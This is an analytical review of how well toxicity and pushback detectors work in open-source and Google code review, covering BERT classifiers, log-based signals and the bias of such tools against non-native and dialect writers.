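On sentences from issues, BERT's precision and recall were both about 0.9, averaged over the two classes. The random forest had 0.75 and 0.67.

Averages over two classes can hide a useless classifier. The paper recommends the support vector machine on issue comments for projects without the hardware to run BERT, citing a precision of 0.93. That figure averages 1.0 for comments with a tone and 0.87 for comments without one, but the classifier found only 3% of the comments with a tone, or about 22 of 718.

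BERT's scores seem sensitive to how it is trained. On kernel emails it scored 0.94 with undersampling and 0.91 with no balancing, but with oversampling it fell into the same range as the older methods. Ferreira and colleagues also retrained ToxiCR, which also uses BERT, on the same emails. Its F1 score for the first step, averaged over both classes, was 0.57, compared with 0.94 for their own version. They attribute the difference to their data augmentation and class balancing, but BERT did nearly as well without balancing, so augmentation would have to explain most of the gap.

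The evaluation may overstate how well the classifiers perform. The researchers chose BERT's settings on one split of the data and then cross-validated, apparently on the whole collection, so some of the test texts had probably influenced the settings. They kept the tuning and test data separate for the older methods. The kernel study also reports 337 distinct sentences with a tone, but the classifier used 393. If some sentences appear twice, a few may have been in both the training and the test data. The difference could also come from splitting the emails differently.

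### Jokes, commands and irony

The paper breaks down the second step's errors by tone, separating civil sentences that BERT flagged as uncivil from uncivil sentences that it missed.

| Collection | Tone | Misclassified by BERT | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel emails | Friendly joke | 29% | Wrong flag |
| Kernel emails | Commanding | 22% | Wrong flag |
| Kernel emails | Irony | 17% | Miss |
| Kernel emails | Threat | 15% | Miss |
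| Kernel emails | Vulgarity | 15% | Miss |
| Kernel emails | Sadness | 14% | Wrong flag |
| Issue comments | Friendly joke | 26% | Wrong flag |
| Issue comments | Criticising oppression | 18% | Wrong flag |
| Issue comments | Considerateness | 14% | Wrong flag |
| Issue comments | Dissatisfaction | 13% | Wrong flag |

In the GitHub issues, BERT missed no more than 10% of the sentences with any uncivil tone, so its worst errors there were all false positives. "Criticising oppression" means someone with less power objecting to the conduct of someone with more, as in a complaint about a project's "heavy-handed and dismissive approach to moderation". A project that used this classifier would sometimes flag people for criticising its moderators.

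The kernel percentages rest on very few sentences: 28.57% fits two of seven jokes, and 22.22% fits two of nine commands. The issue figures are firmer but still come from small samples, at about six of 23 jokes and three of 17 criticisms of oppression. The classifiers did badly on jokes in both collections, perhaps partly because the researchers had removed the emojis that often mark them. Swearing should be easy to recognise, and three of the older methods missed none of the vulgar kernel sentences, but BERT missed 15%.

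### Why the previous message made BERT worse

When Ferreira and colleagues joined each message to the one before it and retrained BERT, it became worse at recognising messages with a tone in both collections. This is surprising because the human raters read the earlier messages before judging a sentence.

| Messages with a tone | Precision, message alone | Precision, with previous | Recall, message alone | Recall, with previous |
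|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel emails | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Issue comments | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

For the kernel emails, these rates imply that the number of purely technical emails wrongly passed to the second step rose from about 21 to 59, and the number of missed emails from about 13 to 49. Wrong decisions about technical comments in the issues roughly tripled, from about 52 to 160.

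The researchers attribute this to branching conversations, where the message that matters may not be the latest one. For example, a kernel developer may be answering an objection from five emails earlier.

A simpler explanation is that BERT could not distinguish the message it had to classify from the one before it. If a polite technical answer follows an angry email, the joined text contains anger but is labelled as having no tone. A message and its predecessor differed in this way in at most 7.76% of kernel emails (about 119) and 8.05% of issue comments (about 444). The researchers dismissed this explanation because they considered these shares too small, but including the previous message added only about 74 errors for the emails and 137 for the issues, so such mix-ups could account for the entire decline.

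The set-up may also have contributed. The researchers reused the settings that had worked best for single messages, so they never tuned BERT for the longer texts. BERT is also limited to 512 tokens, so if a long earlier message came first, the program may have cut off part of the message it was supposed to classify.

The experiment therefore shows that adding the previous message doesn't help BERT when it has a few hundred examples to learn from, but it is weak evidence that context is useless. In a study by Ehsani and colleagues, a student labelled the comment "Calm down, Please." as impatience, but two of the researchers decided that it was not uncivil after reading the rest of the thread. On the other hand, Ferreira and colleagues cite a study by Murgia and colleagues in which earlier discussion did not help human raters agree on the emotions in issue comments. A fairer test would mark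 where one message ends and the next begins, which BERT's design allows, or use a language model that can process the whole thread.

The researchers also conclude that context helps classify difficult tones, because BERT made no errors on jokes, commands, sadness and threats in the kernel emails when it also had the previous message. Judging by the percentages, that improvement comes from about seven sentences. In the GitHub issues, with context, the error rate fell by 16 percentage points on jokes but rose by 23 on sadness and 14 on sincere apologies.

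### From the kernel to GitHub and back

Ferreira and colleagues then trained each classifier on one collection and tested it on the other. BERT still scored highest on their main measure, but its score fell to 0.62 in both directions.

When trained on kernel emails and tested on GitHub issue comments, BERT identified comments with a tone with a precision of 0.39 and a recall of about 0.30. It would have found about 215 of the 718 and wrongly selected about 337 technical comments. Logistic regression had a recall of 0.88 but a precision of 0.16, so it selected nearly 4,000 of the 5,511 comments. When BERT was trained on issue comments and tested on kernel emails, its precision was 0.51 and its recall only 0.10, so it missed about nine in ten emails with a tone, including most of the uncivil ones.

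The second step performed worst on civil sentences. When the classifiers were trained on kernel emails and tested on issues, their precision for civil sentences was between 0.35 and 0.53 and their recall between 0.29 and 0.56. BERT classified more than half of the considerate sentences as uncivil, both when moving from emails to issues and from issues to emails. One example of considerateness in the kernel study is a suggestion to fix something right away that ends "don't you think?". The kernel-trained BERT also wrongly flagged more than half of the sentences expressing confusion, sadness, dissatisfaction or criticism of oppression, and more than half of the commands.

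The paper nevertheless concludes that BERT can be used on a new platform to recognise messages without a tone and uncivil sentences, because its precision and recall were above 0.90 for the messages and above 0.75 for the sentences. These scores are less impressive than they look because 87% of comments in the issues had no tone and 72% of the sentences with a tone were uncivil. A program that always chose the more common label would have had perfect recall for that label, with a precision of 0.87 for comments without a tone and 0.72 for uncivil sentences.

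Part of the failure probably comes from the labels. Confusion, expectation, dissatisfaction and criticism of oppression occur only in the issues collection, so a classifier trained on kernel emails had no examples of them. The researchers had also adjusted their rules for eight of the original 16 tones, so the same kind of sentence is sometimes labeled differently in the two collections. The subject matter also differs. Kernel reviewers discuss a proposed solution, whereas people who open issues describe a problem, often because something has annoyed them.

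### Installing a classifier trained elsewhere

A classifier's high score on one platform therefore does not predict how many people it will wrongly flag on another. If a GitHub project installed the version trained on kernel emails and got the same results as in the test, about 337 technical comments would reach the second step, which can only label their sentences civil or uncivil and tends to choose uncivil. Flagging half of them would produce about 170 wrong flags. The classifier could correctly flag at most about 145 uncivil comments, assuming the first step finds them as often as other comments with a tone. Most flags would then be wrong, even in threads that maintainers had locked as too heated.

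By contrast, the version trained on GitHub issues would flag few kernel emails, and a maintainer who installed it could easily conclude, wrongly, that the mailing list was civil.

A prompted language model needs no labelled examples from another platform, but it can still misclassify many comments. In *404*, Patrício, Eufrásio and colleagues tested ten small models on 6,879 GitHub comments, including those from Ehsani's collection. The best, GPT-4o-mini, averaged a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.53 for uncivil comments across five styles of prompt, and wrongly flagged about 7% of the civil ones. When the researchers asked for the specific type of incivility, using only Ehsani's comments, the same model assigned an uncivil type to 31% of the comments that had none. Its F1 score was 0.51 for threats but only 0.09 for irony. A project that has a bot classify every comment by type, so that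 it can explain its flags, may therefore get many more false flags.

*PeacemakerBot*, by Gomes, Mesquita and colleagues, describes a GitHub bot that uses separate programs to detect incivility and to explain it. The bot flags a comment if Perspective scores it above 0.75. It sends only flagged comments to a language model, along with up to three earlier comments, to name the type of incivility and suggest a rewrite. The decision to flag still comes from a general-purpose classifier that scores each comment without its thread.

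A project can test a classifier on its own discussions by running it without showing anyone the flags and having people label a sample of both flagged and unflagged messages. The flagged messages are enough to estimate precision, and labeling them would soon show whether the classifier mistakes jokes, brief instructions or complaints about maintainers for incivility. Estimating recall takes much more reading. If 7% of messages are uncivil, as in the kernel sample, a thousand random messages contain about 70 uncivil ones, enough to measure recall only to within about 12 percentage points.

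## Google's detection of pushback from code review logs

A reviewer can wear an author down without writing anything uncivil, for example by asking for one more small change after each revision. A classifier that reads comments one at a time would probably miss this behavior, but it can still be pushback, which depends on how the author experiences a blocked review. Egelman and colleagues tried to detect pushback at Google using logs from its developer tools, which record who worked on a review and for how long, rather than the wording of comments.

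The idea of detecting pushback from logs came from interviews with 14 Google developers. Those who had experienced pushback described asking colleagues for advice, rewriting code, adding explanations and bringing in a manager or an expert. All of this takes time, and much of it leaves a record. Google eventually accepts almost all changes, so the rejection rate, though a simpler signal, would have revealed little.

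### Three signals and their thresholds

| Signal | What it counts | Median | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of review | Batches of comments from the author or a reviewer | 3 | 9 |
| Reviewing time | Time all reviewers spend reading, commenting or looking things up | 4 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Shepherding time | Time the author spends on the change between requesting review and merging it | 13 minutes | 112 minutes |

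Both time signals count only active work recorded in the logs, so they exclude time spent waiting for a reply or talking in person.

The researchers set each threshold at the 90th percentile, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary", so each signal flags roughly the top tenth of reviews. Some long reviews are useful, such as those in which an experienced developer is teaching a new one, so the researchers had to find out how often flagged reviews involved conflict.

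### Developers' own reports as the check

The researchers chose 1,250 reviews: 250 with no flags, 600 with one, 300 with two and 100 with all three. They invited 2,500 developers to each rate one review they had taken part in and one they had not. Of the responses, 606 came from authors rating their own reviews for the five feelings that make up pushback. An author counted as frustrated if they reported "a moderate amount" or "a lot" of frustration with the review, apart from the difficulty of the coding itself.

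| What the author reported | No flags | All three flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration | 1% | 27% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Conflict between people | 0% | 22% | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Approval withheld too long | 4% | 27% | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Excessive changes requested | 1% | 16% | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Negative feelings about similar changes in future | 4% | 8% | 0.06 | 0.87 |

In the precision and recall calculations, a review counted as flagged if it had at least one flag of any kind. About nine in ten flagged reviews had not frustrated their authors. Based on the paper's other figures, only about a quarter had caused any of the five feelings.

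Long reviews may also be frustrating simply because the change is large, so the researchers ran a regression that controlled for the size of the change, the author's seniority, the number of reviewers and other factors. They reported the results as odds ratios, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Compared with an unflagged review, a review with many rounds and a long reviewing time had 21 times the odds of frustrating its author, 13 times the odds of excessive requests and seven times the odds of withheld approval. For reviews that also had a long shepherding time, the ratios were 45, 20 and 14.

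These ratios are large partly because few authors of unflagged reviews complained. Only about one in 120 reported frustration, and one more would have cut the first ratio roughly in half.

Reviews that took both the author and the reviewer a long time but had few rounds were not significantly more likely to cause pushback than unflagged reviews. Authors seemed to mind most when a reviewer sent short comments over nine or more rounds and each batch took a lot of work to address. They were much more content when a reviewer spent a long time on detailed feedback and gave it all at once.

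### Recall in ordinary use

The high recall owes a lot to the sample. Four fifths of the surveyed reviews had at least one flag, but in ordinary work the share must be between about 10% and 30%, since each signal flags a tenth. If it is 20%, then

recall = 0.2 × precision / (0.2 × precision + 0.8 × rate among unflagged reviews)

For withheld approval, this gives a recall of 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.032), or about 0.38, far below the published 0.93. Recall would be about 0.73 for frustration, 0.64 for excessive requests and 0.27 for negative feelings about future changes. These are rough estimates from a handful of complaints about unflagged reviews, but the assumed 20% also reproduces the paper's estimated overall rates for Google, which range from 2% to 5% depending on the feeling.

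Recall for conflict would stay at 1.00, because none of the roughly 120 authors with unflagged reviews reported conflict. But a sample that small can't rule out a true rate of 2.5%, and at that rate the signals would miss half of all conflicts.

Egelman and colleagues expected lower recall in ordinary use too, but they also expected higher precision. The shortage of unflagged reviews in the sample is not a reason to expect higher precision, because precision depends only on flagged reviews.

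Two other checks were more encouraging. Developers surveyed volunteered 210 reviews with problems such as nitpicking or confrontational comments, and the signals would have flagged 93% of them. People may remember long quarrels more easily than short ones, however, which could inflate that figure. Developers who had not taken part in a review also saw more frustration in the flagged ones. The odds that they thought the author was frustrated were 4.8 times as high for a review with many rounds and a long reviewing time as for an unflagged review. A colleague called in to help can therefore often recognise the problem.

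### Exchanging text and logs between Google and GitHub

Qiu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Google tested the log signals on open-source discussions and a text classifier on Google's reviews. The text classifier added scores for identity attacks and sentiment to STRUDEL's measures of toxicity and politeness. The researchers retrained both classifiers on each collection, so their results show whether the same kinds of evidence work elsewhere, but not whether a project can use an already trained classifier without retraining it.

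GitHub doesn't record active working time. The researchers replaced rounds with the number of comments, and shepherding time with the elapsed time between the opening of a pull request and its last comment. They had no substitute for reviewing time, which was the most informative signal at Google.

They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A classifier that guesses at random gets a score equal to the share of positive examples, which was 0.33 for toxicity and 0.38 for pushback.

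| Collection | Positive threads | Negative threads | Text | Logs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic GitHub issues | 80 | 160 | 0.907 | 0.516 | 0.895 |
| Toxic GitHub pull requests | 102 | 204 | 0.844 | 0.665 | 0.871 |
| Pushback at Google | 493 | 809 | 0.757 | 0.693 | 0.755 |
| Pushback on GitHub | 201 | 323 | 0.447 | 0.445 | 0.455 |

At Google, text-based classifiers detected pushback better than those based on log signals, even though Google's researchers had designed the signals for this purpose. Adding the log signals to text did not improve detection. On GitHub, neither approach detected pushback much better than chance. Combining text and log signals significantly outperformed text alone only in the collection of toxic pull requests. That gain was small and may be unreliable, because the ten test runs appear to have used the same test set of only about 100 threads.

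The comparison put the logs at a disadvantage in two ways. For the toxicity collections, the researchers matched toxic and non-toxic threads by total comment length, which removed some of the difference that a comment count could have detected. For pushback on GitHub, they surveyed people only about pull requests with 10 to 50 comments, which excluded the shortest and longest discussions.

The text classifier was held back by its training labels, which applied to whole threads. Every comment in a pushback thread counted as pushback, including the friendly ones. For one test on GitHub, the researchers labelled only the passages that survey respondents had picked out as examples. The text classifier then did better than the log-based one (0.534 against 0.471), but still not well.

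Most of the difference between Google's precision of 0.757 and the 0.06 to 0.11 in the earlier study comes from how the researchers counted pushback. In Qiu's collection, a review counted as pushback if any respondent reported any element of it, and 38% of the reviews met that definition. If the true share is 11%, about what the earlier survey suggests, precision would fall from 0.757 to about 0.39, and the logs' precision would fall from 0.693 to about 0.31.

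Adding text to the log data also means judging people's manners, which using the logs alone had avoided. In Google's reviews, "thanks for" and "could you" were significantly more common where nobody had reported pushback. A classifier that learns this pattern may be more likely to flag reviewers who leave such phrases out.

### Which developers meet more pushback

Egelman and colleagues thought the log signals were too imprecise to judge single reviews but good enough to compare groups. Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022) used them to compare groups at Google in *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, and found that women had 21% higher odds of pushback than men. Compared with White developers, the odds were 54% higher for Black developers, 42% higher for Asian developers and 15% higher for Latinx developers. If one in ten changes by White developers met pushback,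 for example, 54% higher odds would mean about one in seven for Black developers.

The researchers found that Asian developers faced more pushback than White developers. They had expected less, because a common stereotype casts Asian developers as good engineers.

Age had the strongest effect. Murphy-Hill says in an InfoQ interview, *Unmasking Dev Productivity*, that developers aged 60 or over were about three times as likely as new graduates to have a high-pushback review. More senior and longer-serving developers were less likely to have one. Some very senior engineers complained that they couldn't get a proper review because colleagues assumed they knew what they were doing.

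Murphy-Hill and Cheng estimate that the excess pushback takes up more than 1,000 hours of Google engineers' time a day, or about 4% of the time engineers spend responding to reviewers. Engineers who are not White or not male lose this time.

The study interprets the gaps through role congruity theory, the idea that people judge others less favourably for not fitting the stereotype of their job. Murphy-Hill concedes in the interview that it is hard to determine causes in large studies like this. A comparison this large presumably relies on logs, since nobody surveys the author of every change. If so, the gaps could also come partly from differences in the work, such as one group being given harder changes.

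Hiding the author's name is one way to separate these explanations. In *Using research to make code review more equitable* (2022), Murphy-Hill describes a trial in which 300 Google developers reviewed code without seeing who had written it. Reviews took about as long as before, and their quality seemed unchanged. The author was harder to guess for some types of review. The post doesn't report whether the gaps in pushback narrowed, which would suggest that reviewers were reacting to the author's identity. If the gaps stayed the same, the nature of the changes or the way people write would be a more likely cause.

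### What else makes a review long

The log signals don't depend directly on anyone's English, so a reviewer can be curt, misspell words or swear without adding a round of review. But many things besides conflict make a review long. Respondents left 320 comments on flagged reviews, and only 12 mentioned conflict. Time zones and delays came up in 25, Google's certification in coding style in 15, and large or complex changes in 14. One author attributed the frustration to "how weak was my knowledge of C++ and internal coding style", while another enjoyed learning from the reviewer.

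A language barrier could lengthen a review in the same way. If an author misunderstands a request and fixes the wrong thing, the reviewer has to explain again and the author has to reply again, which adds two rounds of comments. Three such misunderstandings would take a review from the median of three rounds to the threshold of nine, even if everyone stayed friendly. The number of rounds, the signal that mattered most in Egelman's results, could therefore reintroduce bias against people who write in a second language.

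These studies did not test this argument. None compared flags by first language, and Egelman's regression did not control for it. A direct test would compare log-based flag rates for native and non-native speakers in reviews whose authors reported no pushback.

Open-source projects can measure only elapsed time. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) cites evidence from the browser engines WebKit and Blink that reviews go faster when author and reviewer work for the same organisation. A threshold based on elapsed time would therefore tend to flag contributors from outside the reviewer's organisation, along with those whose reviewers are in distant time zones.

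The signals can also miss serious abuse. *Interpersonal Conflicts During Code Review* (2022) defines conflict as including a negative emotional reaction, which a log can't record. A cruel comment can be written in a minute, and if the change's author then gives up, as some kernel developers did after uncivil emails, the review ends early and its log looks unremarkable. A reviewer who ignores a change also adds no rounds or active time, which may be one reason the signals seem to miss so many cases of withheld approval.

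A flag from the logs applies to a whole review and doesn't identify who is at fault. Egelman and colleagues suggest that a bot could tell both sides that their review is unusually long and propose talking in person, asking another expert or splitting the change. They advise against reporting flagged reviews to managers or human resources. A manager who saw that a new developer had needed nine rounds might well conclude that the developer was slow, when the reviewer had caused the extra rounds.

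## Bias against non-native, dialect and terse writers

A developer who has found a fault in a change but knows little English may write "Why you remove this?" A fluent colleague might ask the same question with a "could you" and a word of thanks. Both people behaved equally well, so if a classifier scores the first wording as more toxic, it penalises the writer's English.

No published study appears to have measured whether classifiers' error rates on developers' comments vary with the writer's first language, nationality or terseness. imranraad's model card for the retrained ToxiShield states "No subpopulation disaggregation performed", meaning that its results weren't broken down by group. Raman and colleagues saw little reason to expect systematic bias in STRUDEL, but warned that its performance might differ across subpopulations. The existing evidence comes from other languages, dialects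 and platforms. It can make a bias plausible, but a project can't use it to determine how large the bias is.

Bias against non-native English writers could affect many people. *Write in English, Nobody Understands Your Language Here* (Bhuiyan, Bala Kumar and Staicu, 2026) cites a 2017 survey in which nearly a quarter of the open-source community reported limited English. Using language detection, the paper also found that the share of GitHub messages in languages other than English rose from 4.2% in 2015 to 11.3% in 2025. Nobody knows how many of the remaining messages were written by people who learned English as a second language.

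### German text and Perspective

Perspective gives German text higher scores than text in other languages. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) used it to score about 2.7 million random tweets from 11 European countries. The median score was 0.075 in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, and 0.023 in the other countries.

To check whether people in German-speaking countries are ruder on Twitter, the researchers machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. The median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. Scores for Italian tweets hardly changed in translation, so the translation software was probably not making everything politer. A platform that removed tweets above a fixed threshold would, on average, remove four times as many in German as in English translation.

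The cause is unknown. German tweets with and without letters such as "ä" had similar median scores. A few exact scores made up more than a tenth of all German scores, which suggests a fault in the model.

This bias is against German text, so it may well not affect German developers who write in English. But it shows that a single threshold can lead to different outcomes for two groups who say the same thing. Nogara and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Perspective's scores changed significantly when researchers reordered the words of a sentence or switched it from active to passive voice. That finding is more relevant to second-language English, because learners often carry over the word order of their first language.

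### African American English

Research on dialect bias in toxicity classifiers goes back to 2019. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues found that widely used hate-speech datasets linked features of African American English with toxicity, and that models trained on them were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. The classifiers tended to label tweets in African American English abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

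A more recent test suggests that the problem persists in at least one widely used model. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, a version of BERT trained on Jigsaw's public data, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The African American English tweets had an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the others, and the model flagged more of them at every threshold between the extremes.

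Ghimire calls these flags false positives, but nobody had checked whether the tweets were harmless. Another model had assigned the dialect labels, and the two sets of tweets also differed in topic. The test therefore shows a difference in scores, but not how much of it is error. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) dealt with part of this problem by controlling for grammar, types of words and meaning. Most of the six methods it compared were still biased against African American English expressions.

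The bias begins with the people who label the training data. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) explains that annotators' perceptions of toxicity correlate strongly with signs of African American English, and that models tend to amplify this correlation. To reduce the bias, the researchers used adversarial training, which penalises a classifier for relying on information that reveals the dialect. This substantially reduced false positives on African American English and barely affected the detection of hate speech.

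Toxicity classifiers could be biased against second-language English in the same way if its typical features were more common in comments that annotators had labelled toxic. *Detecting English Writing Styles For Non-native Speakers* (2012) describes a classifier that distinguished native from non-native writers' comments with 74.5% accuracy, partly by detecting missing articles, as in "in middle" for "in the middle". It made more errors when the non-native writers were more fluent. But no one has shown that these features are more common in developers' comments labelled toxic.

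The figures for African American English can't be assumed to apply to second-language writers, because African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar, while second-language English varies with the writer's first language and fluency. Ghimire, a non-native speaker from Nepal, points out that schools there taught Standard American English. Someone who writes careful textbook English may use fewer unfamiliar expressions than many native speakers.

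### The same statements in ten varieties of English

*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested how language models rate the toxicity of the same content in different dialects and languages. The researchers took statements that people had rated for toxicity and used software to rewrite them in ten varieties of English, including Indian, Nigerian and Singapore English. Three small language models then rated each version from 1 (harmless) to 5. The researchers did the same for nine other groups of languages and dialects, using machine translation for most of them.

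They measured how much a model's accuracy depended on the dialect:

dialectal consistency = 1 − average of |accuracy on the standard variety − accuracy on the dialect|

For English, consistency ranged from 96.1% to 97.8%, so accuracy differed by two to four percentage points on average. All three models did best on standard English.

The consistency measure can conceal wrong flags. Suppose that rewriting 1,000 statements in Indian English made a model rate 50 harmless ones as toxic but corrected its ratings of 50 others. Accuracy would be unchanged and consistency would be perfect, despite the 50 new false positives. The models matched the human ratings only about half the time across all the languages, so many such offsetting changes were possible.

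The study is closer to second-language English than the work on African American English is, because many people who write Indian, Nigerian or Singapore English also speak another language. But software produced the wording, the statements had nothing to do with code, and the three models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

### How politeness features count against brief requests

A classifier that uses politeness as evidence could be biased against terse and non-native writers even if its toxicity score were fair. STRUDEL takes its politeness score from a detector that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) describe in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*. They collected nearly 11,000 two-sentence requests from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. Five US residents rated each request for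 politeness as if a co-worker had emailed it.

The researchers scaled the ratings so that an average request scored 0, with a standard deviation of 0.7. They then calculated the average score of Wikipedia requests with particular features.

| Feature | Example | Average politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks or appreciation | "I really appreciate that you've done them." | 0.87 |
| "Please" in mid-sentence | "Could you please say more" | 0.49 |
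| "Could you" or "would you" | | 0.47 |
| Hedge | "I suggest we start with" | 0.14 |
| "Can you" or "will you" | | 0.09 |
| Direct question | "What is your native language?" | −0.27 |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 |
| "You" at the start | "You've reverted yourself" | −0.30 |
| Direct start | "So can you retrieve it or not?" | −0.43 |

The position of "please" alone makes a difference of 0.79, more than one standard deviation. A learner may find it easier to put the word first. "Please add test" is a simple command, but "Could you please add a test?" needs a modal verb, a change of word order and an article. Someone who translates a request word for word may also leave out "could you" if the original language doesn't use an equivalent.

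These averages can't be added together, because polite features tend to occur together. The detector instead learns a weight for each feature and for individual words. Because STRUDEL also uses Perspective's score, a low politeness score doesn't always produce a flag, but low scores may have contributed to STRUDEL's extra false positives in the 2020 benchmark.

The politeness detector is not very reliable on technical discussion. After training on Wikipedia, it classified 67.5% of Stack Exchange requests correctly, compared with 80.9% for human raters and 50% for guessing. These were the easier cases, because the researchers had left out the middle half of the politeness scale. Every request ended with a question mark, so the detector had few examples of typical review comments such as "Fix indentation."

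Researchers have nevertheless applied the detector to developers from many countries. In *Analysing Developers Affectiveness through Markov chain Models* (2018), they used it on comments from the issue tracker Jira and thought the risk of bias from culturally similar raters was reduced. But all the raters lived in the United States, so the detector still measures everyone's comments against American expectations.

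Qiu and colleagues gave their classifier a count of each politeness feature. When they trained it on toxic GitHub threads, the most important inputs after Perspective's scores were the counts of second-person pronouns, negative words and first-person pronouns. "You" was the most over-represented word in toxic pull-request comments, and "why" was also in the top ten. "Could you" was more common in non-toxic comments, just as it was more common in Google's code reviews without pushback.

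These patterns come from real toxicity, so learning them may well improve a classifier's overall accuracy, but reviewers who ask many plain "why" questions would be wrongly flagged more often. Polite phrases can also hide hostility. One toxic comment that the classifier missed began with "Please consider" and demanded that someone get a pull request closed "ASAP".

### Why short comments are harder to classify

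In ToxiCR's simpler versions, a word's weight is proportional to its share of the comment. In "Kill this line", the word "kill" makes up a third of the text. In "I think we could probably kill this line, what do you think?", it makes up a twelfth, so it has a quarter of the weight, even though the longer comment isn't any kinder. BERT doesn't use these weights, but a short comment gives it less context too. Qiu and colleagues suspect that short comments are one reason their text classifier did worse on pull requests than on issues.

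Terse writers may be fluent in English. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that Stack Exchange users with the highest reputation were less polite than those with the lowest. Wikipedia editors became less polite after winning an election to a higher position. A classifier that relies on politeness could therefore wrongly flag experienced maintainers as well as newcomers with little English.

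Training on developers' own comments may reduce the problem. Two thirds of ToxiCR's dataset comes from OpenStack, an international project. If reviewers there often wrote brief or ungrammatical comments that the raters labelled non-toxic, training on them could have made ToxiCR less likely to flag similar ones, but nobody has checked whether it did.

### How people misread each other

Human readers make similar mistakes, and classifiers learn from their labels. OpenStack's *Non-native English speakers*, a contributor guide that grew out of a 2017 conference talk, notes that some people use simple sentences because long ones are hard to write. But it describes Americans and Australians as the ones who are "often very direct, even terse", which can seem rude to people from other cultures. It advises writers to open an email with a greeting or a compliment, especially if the main point is negative.

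A literal translation can also sound more agreeable than its author intended. The guide's example is the Japanese business phrase "zensho shimasu", which literally means "I'll do my best" but in practice means no. Nothing in the English version would lead a classifier to flag it, but a colleague could easily take it for a promise.

Polite phrases can cause offence. In an essay for Shopify's engineering blog, Swati Swoboda, a development manager born in India, recalls growing up with the idea that a question full of "please" was insulting. A request for the time could be as short as "Time?" After moving to Canada, Swoboda began adding "please" to requests, and a relative said it sounded tacked on. The American raters who marked down "please" at the start of a sentence may have heard it the same way. Swoboda also writes that a German or Russian developer may find Canadian feedback patronising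 because it surrounds criticism with praise.

Both accounts draw on personal experience, and neither measures how common such misunderstandings are. They do show that a terse comment has no fixed level of rudeness for a classifier to detect. The Linux contributors faced the same difficulty when they disagreed about a colleague's kernel email.

People who write in another language can also be targets of hostility. Bhuiyan and colleagues found 3,801 messages on GitHub with the phrase "write in English", along with 1,334 requests to write in Chinese, 717 in Japanese, 182 in Russian and 149 in Korean. They read 500 issues containing such phrases. In projects that mostly used English, the remarks were often reminders of what the project expected. Some maintainers were more accommodating. One welcomed a comment in Russian and offered to use translation tools.

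The paper's title comes from a less friendly remark in a real project, "Nobody understands your language here." The remark contains no insult or swear word, so a classifier could easily miss it. A project that worried only about wrong flags would overlook this harm to the same group of writers.

### "You are repeating creating this"

Wording can be hard to separate from hostility, as in one comment from the 2026 GitHub study. A maintainer answered spam in an issue with "Stop doing this. You are repeating creating this," then threatened to have the person banned and ended with "Last warning!" Rahman and colleagues quote this as an example of hostility framed as moderation.

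The researchers' reading is defensible. The comment opens with a command, accuses someone directly and makes a public threat. A contributor who had posted the same issue several times by mistake could feel unwelcome, which is their test for toxicity.

On the other hand, the maintainer was dealing with spam, and said what behaviour had to stop and what would happen if it continued, without insulting anyone. A warning is also milder than an immediate ban. Another maintainer in the same study told a user to "Get a life", which is much harder to defend as moderation.

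The second sentence presumably means "You keep creating this." A more idiomatic version of the whole comment might read: "Please stop opening these issues. You've already opened several, and if this continues, I'll have to ask for a ban. This is the last warning." The threat is the same, but some readers would find the tone calmer. Nothing in the study shows how much the unusual grammar influenced the researchers, or whether they would also have called the idiomatic version hostile.

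The comment does not show the maintainer's first language, and a fluent writer in a hurry could have made the same mistake. People also made the judgement, so it is not a classifier error. But if such comments are labelled "toxic" in a training set, a classifier could learn to associate hostility with the phrasing as well as with the threat.

### The missing experiment

To separate wording from content, researchers could give classifiers the same civil comment in fluent, non-native and terse English. The examples below are invented.

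| Version | Comment | Politeness features |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | "Could you please add a test for the empty list? Thanks!" | "Could you", "please" in mid-sentence, thanks |
| Non-native | "Please add test for case when list is empty." | "Please" at the start |
| Terse | "Add test for empty list." | None |

Developers with different first languages should write the non-native versions themselves, because errors added by software may not resemble those people make. Raters from several countries should then judge each version without seeing the others. If they find all three versions civil, every flag is a false positive. If they find the terse version rude, a flag on it would match their opinion, and the question would be whose opinion the classifier should follow.

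The number of comments depends on how small a difference the experiment has to detect. For two independent groups with false-positive rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 10%,

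n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 431

An experiment with three independent groups would therefore need about 430 comments in each, or 1,290 in total. If the researchers used a stricter significance level of 2.5% to account for comparing the fluent version with each of the other two, they would need about 520 per group.

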